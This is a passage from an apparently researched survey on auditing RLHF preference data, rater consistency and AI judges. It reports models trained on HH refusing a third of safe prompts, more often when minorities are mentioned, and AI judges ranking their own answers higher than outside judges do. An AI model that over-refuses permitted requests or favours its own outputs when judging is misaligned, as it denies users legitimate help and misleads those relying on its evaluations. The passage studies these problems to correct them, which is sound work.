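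A sparse autoencoder then describes this difference with a few features. It is a small network that compresses its input into features, sets most of them to zero, and approximately rebuilds the input from the rest. Suppose feature 1 is the first number minus the second, which gives 1.0, and feature 2 is the second plus the third, which gives −0.4. The network keeps feature 1, which is stronger, and sets feature 2 to zero. If its learned pattern for feature 1 is (0.5, −0.5, 0), it rebuilds the difference as (0.5, −0.5, 0), fairly close to the original. Training adjusts the weights to make these reconstructions as accurate as possible.

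Movva and colleagues train a separate autoencoder for each dataset. Each autoencoder has 32 features and keeps about four per pair of answers. A positive value means answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does.

To work out what feature 1 represents, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "refuses the user's request". It does this five times, each with a different sample of pairs. GPT-5 mini then checks each description on 300 other pairs, marking 1 if it fits A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. For the email pair, GPT-5 mini should mark 1, which agrees with the feature's positive value.

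The researchers keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant. The threshold for significance is fairly low, at a correlation of about 0.18 with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features. The average correlation was only 0.33. Movva and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a starting point and advise developers to read examples before relying on them.

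The votes come in only at the last step, a separate regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is A's word count minus B's, and α, β and γ are fitted to the votes. Without the length term, raters who only prefer longer answers would seem to dislike refusals, which are usually short.

The researchers compare A's predicted win rate when A has the feature with its rate when B has it, which makes the result easier to read. Suppose that, for answers of equal length, the log-odds of A winning are −0.64 if A refuses and 0.64 if B refuses. A then wins 34.5% of the time when it refuses and 65.5% when B does, a difference of −31 percentage points. If every extra 100 words adds 0.4 to the log-odds, the refusal in the email pair, which is 100 words shorter, has log-odds of −1.04 and a 26% chance of winning.

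### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested whether the features could predict votes as well as a reward model given the full text. They measured this with AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward models 0.766. The features achieved on average 67% of the reward model's gain over chance, but the share ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH.

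On HH, the reward model scored 0.789, the full embeddings 0.647 and the features 0.587, so most of the drop came before the autoencoder turned the embeddings into features. Part of the drop may be because the embeddings leave out the prompt, since adding information about how the prompt and answer interact raised their score to 0.674.

Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing, and the audit had not used these explanations. In 5,000 comparisons, an AI judge found that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The judge ignored whether a feature usually won or lost votes, so a rater's praise for mentioning sustainability counted as a match even for a feature that usually lost them. The test therefore supports the audit's choice of topics more than the direction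 of the preferences it reported.

The audit also leaves out a lot of the data. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. So the audit can't measure how often raters reward a confident factual mistake. They also removed non-English prompts, which make up most of Community Alignment.

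### What the votes rewarded

The table lists some of the strongest preferences. The researchers randomly swap which answer is A, so an answer with the feature has a win rate of roughly 50% plus half the change.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Approximate win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 35% | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses Markdown headings, lists or bold text | +19 | 60% | 45% |
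| HH | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 43% | 9% |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 43% | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 33% | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 26% | 16% |

Datasets can contain opposite preferences. Refusals win about 35% of the time on LMArena, but refusals of violent or illegal requests win about 57% of the time in HH. If a developer mixed equal numbers of these pairs, refusals would win about 46% of the time, and the conflict would look like near indifference.

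LMArena's voters judged replies to their own prompts, so those who voted on a refusal had usually just been refused. They may also have disliked the way the model refused. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study, found that direct refusals consistently produced the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. But LMArena voters often had to choose between a refusal and full compliance, so their votes can't show whether a more helpful refusal would have satisfied them.

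Movva and colleagues doubt that hostility to environmentalism is the main reason Community Alignment's raters tended to reject answers that mention sustainability, since 75% of the raters place themselves in the political center or on the left. In their examples, the rejected answers bring up sustainability when the user hadn't asked about it. One user wanted elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying secondhand. The instruction to write answers with diverse values may well have produced such digressions, and raters had good reason to reject them.

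The strength of this preference differs significantly by raters' political leaning and country, so their views seem to matter too. Either way, a reward model trained on these votes could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

These findings are correlations, like the counts of lists and bold text, but a model can learn a correlation whether or not raters cared about the feature. What the model learns also depends on the prompts, which Movva and colleagues' method doesn't analyze.

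*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) audits Dolci, the data used to train OLMo 3, by grouping similar prompts and looking for features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers within each group. The grouping matters because a preference for refusals is probably desirable after dangerous requests, but would teach the model to refuse too much if it appeared after ordinary requests for advice.

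They then trained a Llama model on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. Predictions from the dataset as a whole accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much features changed, and predictions for particular groups of prompts accounted for 58%. The audit had flagged refusals as likely to change, and the trained model did score lower on safety. This is good evidence that an audit can predict what training will do, although the main comparison used prompts from Dolci itself.

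### Compressing votes into principles

A language model can also propose explanations directly. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with the judgments instead and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

For the email pair, a language model might propose the principles "select the answer that follows the request" and "select the more detailed answer". Once the model has proposed principles for many pairs, the method groups similar ones and picks one at random from each group. A language model then applies each selected principle to the stored pairs, choosing A, B or "not relevant". The method ranks the principles by correct choices minus incorrect ones and keeps the best. By default, it drops any principle that applies to less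 than 10% of the pairs, which could exclude a rare but serious preference.

Language models' judgments already match many human preferences, so a model might reproduce people's choices without using the principles. To rule this out, Findeis and colleagues reversed every human choice in a sample from AlpacaEval. GPT-4o on its own agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices. It agreed with 66% when it followed principles derived from other reversed examples, so the principles must have carried information about the choices.

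Findeis and colleagues found some of the same preferences when they applied the method to real votes. In Chatbot Arena, the answer with a numbered list won 62.3% of the comparisons where the principle applied. This is close to the 60% for Markdown in the table, but they didn't control for length. Their principles also show only correlations, and several different sets of principles may fit the same votes equally well.

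Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the top ten features or principles from each on five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles also missed LMArena's preference against refusals. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, the principles did better when one regression included both sets, with eight significant results against four. The methods seem to work best together, since the autoencoder tends to find specific features and the language model broad ones.

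Other audits start with a list of traits. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures which personality traits feedback datasets encourage. *Value Imprint* (2024) classifies the values in such datasets and finds that information-seeking and knowledge appear far more often than prosocial or democratic values.

### Reading HH by hand

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 conversations, a tenth of the harmless part of HH. The original raters had tried to provoke a model into harmful behavior, then picked the more harmful of two replies. The dataset records the other reply as preferred. The comparison doesn't show whether that reply was also harmful, but reading it can.

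Only 11.8% of the preferred replies were acceptable, meaning the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and raters had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. A pair in which both replies are harmful can't be used to measure a preference for harmless replies.

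The 43.7% figure may be too high. Chehbouni and colleagues accepted the raters' judgment of which requests were harmful and checked only whether the model had declined them. But some raters asked innocent questions, such as what someone would write while eating alphabet soup, and a normal answer could have counted as harmful. Only one researcher labeled each conversation.

The many failed replies may explain an apparent contradiction with Movva and colleagues, who found that HH raters dislike uncertainty and deflection. Their analysis combines the harmless conversations with the helpful ones, which make up about 73% of the data. Raters looking for help would have rejected a confused reply, but raters trying to avoid harm might have preferred it to a toxic one, and a single average for the whole dataset would hide this difference.

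Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small, older models on HH. A version of GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 61% of unsafe prompts, compared with almost none when trained only on the helpful part. But it also refused 34% of safe prompts and used the word "sorry" in 20% of its answers, up from 0.1%. Some of these apologies expressed confusion, and the researchers' search for stock phrases could count them as refusals.

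Refusals also varied with the group mentioned. The model refused 92% of safe prompts about discrimination when the group was African American, but 30% when the prompt said "young". Terms for some minorities, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appeared more often in the harmless part of HH, so a model could learn to associate those terms with danger. After the researchers removed every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms, the model's overall refusal rate on safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%.

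### Relabeling a thousand votes

After an audit finds an unwanted preference, the developer can try to remove it from the data. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs with the strongest values for the refusal feature, in which voters had almost always chosen the unsafe answer, and swapped the preferred and rejected labels. They then trained a reward model on the modified data and tested it on RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%.

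With the original votes, the reward model scored 8.9% on safety, so it was systematically choosing unsafe answers. With 1,000 labels swapped, it scored 46.2%. This is a gain of 37 percentage points, to about five times the original score, though the paper's abstract describes it as a gain of 37%. Performance on other tasks, including math and following instructions, did not change significantly.

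This is a large effect from well under 1% of the votes the researchers started with. Still, the repaired reward model fails more than half of the safety questions, and the researchers didn't test a chatbot trained with it. Chehbouni and colleagues' results suggest that such a test should include harmless requests, in case the chatbot starts refusing those too.

Swapping the labels on pairs is a much stronger intervention than deleting the pairs. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 pairs in which one answer refuses, and the refusal wins 1,050 of them, or 35%. Deleting 1,000 of the losses raises the refusals' win rate to 52.5%, which is close to even. Swapping their labels instead raises it to 68%, so the reward model learns a clear preference that the voters never expressed.

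Neither approach helps when both answers are bad. If raters chose the less harmful of two harmful answers, swapping the labels would reward the more harmful one. The developer would have to delete the pair or write a better answer.

### Who decides that a vote is wrong?

Movva and colleagues call the LMArena votes misaligned, but the voters presumably got the answers they wanted. Some of the printed examples are hard to defend as training data, including a story about a sexual relationship between a woman and her dog. In another example, a user asked for an interview with a plane crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. One model refused, and another wrote a black comedy. A fiction publisher might keep the vote on this pair, while a company building a chatbot for schools might reverse it.

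These decisions also affect how people compare models, because LMArena uses its votes to rank them. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 labels swapped, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

Letting AI judges decide doesn't settle the question. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) searched HH for individual votes that conflicted with votes on similar prompts. It measured how much a model's confidence in a recorded choice changed after the model saw a similar comparison, then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to examine the most suspicious 5% of the training pairs. Gemini identified 3,873 flawed records. Correcting them raised a new model's accuracy on the original test set only slightly, from 68.45% to 68.96%.

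In the test set, Gemini confirmed 191 errors. When Song and colleagues added judges from Meta and Anthropic, at least two of the three confirmed 118 of them, and all three confirmed only 38. The judges differed mainly in how bad a label had to be to count as an error. No humans re-rated the pairs, so even unanimous verdicts could reflect a bias that the three models share.

Deleting votes that conflict with their neighbors could also remove legitimate minority views. Song and colleagues protect the most unusual prompts from deletion, because a prompt with no close neighbors can look wrong even when it isn't. This doesn't protect unusual preferences on common topics. In Community Alignment, raters strongly favor lists over prose overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer prose, so their votes conflict with most of the others without being mistakes.

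Developers can at least let others inspect their decisions. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, have a language model classify features of each prompt and answer, then apply written rules to decide which answer is better. They store every step, so anyone can recompute the label and see which rule produced it. But if the model misclassifies an answer, the rules will reproduce the mistake, so someone still has to check the classifications.

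## Testing the raters themselves

A feature-based audit of stored votes can show that raters tended to reject a certain kind of item, but not whether they were right or would do the same again. To find that out, a developer has to give the raters items chosen to test them. Many projects instead report how often their raters agree with each other.

### Why agreement is not enough

A common measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa:

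κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each accepted items at random at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common standard for strong agreement, though it notes that many texts argue for 0.80.

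Suppose two raters judge 50 typical and 50 atypical images, all of them valid. Each rater independently accepts 90% of the typical images and 10% of the atypical ones. They both accept 81% of the typical images and both reject 1%, so they agree on 82%. For the atypical images the figures are reversed, so overall agreement is also 82%. Each rater accepts half of all the images, which makes chance agreement 50%, and

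κ = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

This looks respectable, yet each rater has wrongly rejected about 45 of the 50 atypical images.

Now suppose the raters have no such bias, and each accepts 90% of both kinds. They still agree on 82% of the images, but chance agreement is also 82%, so kappa is 0. These raters make far fewer mistakes than the biased raters but get a much lower score, because their few rejections are random slips, while the biased raters' shared bias makes them agree more often than chance would predict.

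Kappa can also be low because raters are looking for something rare. In *BAIT* (2026), two annotators searched 50 news articles for signs of the bandwagon effect and agreed on 45 of them. Their kappa was 0.23 because one had marked only three articles and the other only four.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a formula that helps explain what different tests can find. They write the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t as

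label = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

μ_j is the true label, β_j is error caused by the item's difficulty, ρ_i is the rater's stable tendency, and σ_ijt covers passing causes such as tiredness. Asking the same rater twice reveals σ, and comparing raters reveals differences in ρ. But if every rater makes the same mistake about atypical images, it looks like β, as if those images were simply hard to judge. Only independent evidence of the true label can show that the raters share a bias.

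### Do raters have stable opinions?

Some ratings may not reflect an opinion at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a range that starts with "non-attitudes", answers people give only because someone asked. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention, come next, followed by genuine preferences, which are more stable. Mistakes such as misreading the task fall into a separate category, measurement artifacts.

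One proposed test of raters is to check whether they give the same answer on another day, when the wording changes, and when the items appear in a different order. Another is to check whether they take a consistent position across items about the same value. A rater who consistently misunderstands the question would pass all of these checks.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where someone gave identical answers from the same model scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

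These cases don't show how common the problem is, because the paper doesn't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. It does report conflicting scores for 20% of similar pairs in PRISM (136 of 683). But about half of those 136 pairs contained different answers, which a rater may have had good reason to score differently.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of requests they judged to have the same meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

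They then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater by dividing the variance of the person's scores within a harm topic by the variance in random samples of all that person's scores. According to the paper's summary, removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Both effects are probably smaller than that. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If both halves rated the same prompts, removing either half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The 18.6% figure may combine the two, since 28 is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If so, removing the less consistent raters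 flipped about 11% of the prompts.

The ratio is also questionable because requests on the same topic can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose one rater scores every prompt about self-harm at 95, while another gives 20 to a parent's question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods. The second rater may look less consistent, even though the distinction is sensible.

### Whom the filter removes

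Removing inconsistent raters can introduce a new bias. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters tended to see less harm, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. A developer who dropped them would probably end up with a stricter model. Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted very little of the inconsistency, so the filter may not exclude any particular demographic group, but it could still exclude the views of people who see less harm.

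Filters meant to catch spammers have a similar problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) found that these filters often remove people who disagree instead. Removing fewer than 5% of raters worked best. Beyond that, every method tested moved the average label further from the true average. The methods assume that spammers answer randomly, but in tests with simulated spam, most spammers' answers looked like those of real raters, and the rest tended to give nearly the same answer every time.

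Removing people who fail attention checks can also change the makeup of the sample. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compared 33 people who had failed such checks with 919 who had passed all the study's criteria. The two groups differed on 8 of 10 questionnaires, including those on anxiety, ADHD and autism. Some of these differences may not be real, since people who didn't read the attention checks may not have read the questionnaires either.

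Developers can look for this effect by comparing acceptance rates for each kind of item with and without the removed raters. They can also give inconsistent raters less weight instead of removing them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest both filtering and weighting, but say it is still unknown whether either produces a better reward model.

### Stress and fatigue across a workforce

A rater's judgments may also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could shift many raters' choices in the same direction. If a fraction f of ratings comes from people in a stressed state, and stress changes the chance of choosing a certain answer by δ, the overall chance becomes

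p = p₀ + f · δ

where p₀ is the chance without stress. Suppose 20% of ratings come from stressed raters, and stress raises their chance of choosing the more comforting answer from 50% to 65%. Across all ratings, the chance rises to 53%, which RLHF with β = 0.1 would amplify to about 77% if the two answers started out equally likely.

Averaging doesn't remove this shift, because the raters share it. Shared conditions also reduce the amount of information in the ratings. If raters work in teams of n and the correlation between teammates is ρ, the equivalent number of independent raters is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, for example, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

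The evidence for stress comes mostly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. Some of them may also compare chatbot answers, and those comparisons can involve distressing conversations too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strained raters may favor immediate comfort and unconditional validation over practical advice. They make five predictions:

- Raters choose validating answers more often as their exposure to distressing content accumulates.
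- The resulting models show this style most in conversations about trauma and loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different workforces differ most on prompts related to trauma.
- With distressed users, affected models offer more validation relative to advice or referrals.
- On borderline prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often and refuse less.

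Only the first prediction is about the raters, and testing it requires company records. The proposed audit instead examines models, using 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions. Each model answers every prompt at least five times, both with and without a fixed system prompt. Researchers then measure features such as the number of validating phrases and how early validation appears, and compare some of them with supportive replies written by people.

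No test of this hypothesis has been completed. The planned pilot will compare three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, but GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the new preference pairs for that model. The pilot can therefore test whether the measurements work, but not whether stressed people caused the pattern. Companies also sometimes make a chatbot warmer on purpose, which could also explain the pattern.

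A company could test its raters more directly by placing the same items at random points in their shifts. If their choices didn't change as they worked longer and saw more distressing material, the hypothesis would be much weaker.

### An audit for accept/reject labels

A developer who suspects that raters wrongly reject valid but atypical images can start with hidden repeats, which are inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

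Repeated items can expose a rater who answers almost at random or whose standards drift. They can't measure an individual's consistency very precisely. If a rater matches 16 of 20 earlier answers, the 80% rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Repeated items also can't detect a stable bias. In the kappa example, the biased and unbiased raters would both repeat their own answers 82% of the time.

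Raters can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), raters' repeat judgments matched their earlier ones with an average kappa of 0.69. Agreement between raters was only 0.12 to 0.27 on relevance, structure and scope, so some raters were probably applying different standards.

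To find a shared bias, the developer can mix real images of confirmed typical and atypical cases with the synthetic ones, after matching their resolution. The confirmation should come from something other than appearance, such as a genetic test, because an expert who only looked at the image could share the raters' bias. The test also needs invalid images, because otherwise a rater who accepted everything would get a perfect score.

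Eckman and colleagues recommend that raters pass a test on a "gold set" of items with known labels before they start work. But if the set contains only textbook cases, the test could favor raters who expect every case to be a textbook case.

The developer then calculates the false-rejection rate, the share of valid items that raters reject, separately for each subgroup. The number of items needed in each subgroup is approximately

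n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false-rejection rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if there is no real difference, the test will report one only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. For rates of 20% and 10%,

n = 7.84 · (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196

or about 200 valid items per subgroup. Detecting 30% against 10% takes only about 60, but detecting 15% against 10% takes about 680.

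Each of the 200 ratings should be of a different image. If ten raters judge the same 20 images and their ratings of each image have a correlation of 0.4, the 200 ratings provide only about as much information as 43 independent ones.

This comparison can reveal a bias that every rater shares, but only against subgroups the developer thought to include. A feature-based audit can suggest which subgroups to test. The comparison also uses only real images, so it can't show whether the rejected synthetic images were poorly generated.

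In blind rerating, a second panel, preferably with different training, judges the same synthetic images in random order without seeing the earlier decisions. Eckman and colleagues warn that people who check an AI's suggested label can be swayed by it, and another rater's label could have the same effect.

If the panels disagree mainly about atypical images, their standards differ, though this doesn't show which panel is right. Panels that agree may still share a bias. Blind rerating could also have shown whether the acceptance rate in the bone marrow experiment fell from 38% to 21% because the raters' standard changed.

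The most expensive step is to retrain the generator with a different panel's labels, keeping the images and settings the same. Training on random halves of each panel's labels shows how much the results vary by chance. If the difference between the two panels' models is clearly larger than this variation, the choice of raters affected the model. Testing both models on confirmed atypical cases can then show which labels were more useful. Retraining doesn't reveal why the panels disagreed, and if they share a bias, both models may learn it.

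### AI judges as substitutes

AI judges reduce noise. With randomness turned off, they usually give the same answer every time, so they would pass a test with hidden repeats even if their judgments were poor. Manning's textbook chapter recommends using them for most routine labeling and sending difficult or sensitive cases to people.

AI judges also have consistent preferences of their own. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers with and without Markdown formatting, and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did, while GPT-4o chose it about as often as they did. Because there were only 60 human judgments, the smaller gaps are uncertain, but the largest is unlikely to be due to chance.

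Adding more AI judges helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the number of effective votes was

9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) = 2.18

When all nine AI judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, and the panel as a whole did not do meaningfully better than its best member. Kohli estimates that human panels provide about twice as many effective votes. That comparison favors people because Kohli took the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer, so a mistake shared by most of the labelers would count as correct. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may well make fewer errors, but their errors could still be correlated.

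AI judges can also agree with each other about something people don't value. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five AI judges with human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. Ratings of how natural the language was had a correlation of about 0.36 among AI judges and among people, but only 0.21 between an AI judge and a person. The gap was much smaller when the task had requirements that judges could check, with a correlation of 0.42 between an AI judge and a person and 0.47 between people.

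An AI judge may also favor data it wrote itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on one set of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

A model that prefers its own answers isn't always wrong, since a strong model may write better ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of the preference was justified. The harmful form, in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer, was most persistent on tasks the judge was bad at.

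*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges' votes for their own answers with their votes for other models' answers on questions the judges got wrong. Only 51% of the examples from earlier studies remained statistically significant, so some of the apparent favoritism was probably poor judging.

The bias can reach other models through synthetic data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favored models trained on data from a generator related to the judge. If a developer uses closely related models to write the data, filter it and grade the result, all three can favor the same kinds of text, and this shared bias may raise the final scores.

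Human labels can correct some of these errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that correcting an AI judge's bias requires a set of human-labeled items. With that correction, many AI judgments can give a more precise estimate than a few human ones.

Suppose human labels show that a judge accepts 95% of valid items and 20% of invalid ones, and it accepts 65% of a new batch. The share of valid items in that batch is then (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 60%. This corrects the overall share but doesn't identify which items the judge got wrong, so it can't repair a training set that the judge has already filtered. It can also hide a subgroup whose valid items the judge rejects much more often. If the human labelers share a bias, the correction will reproduce it.
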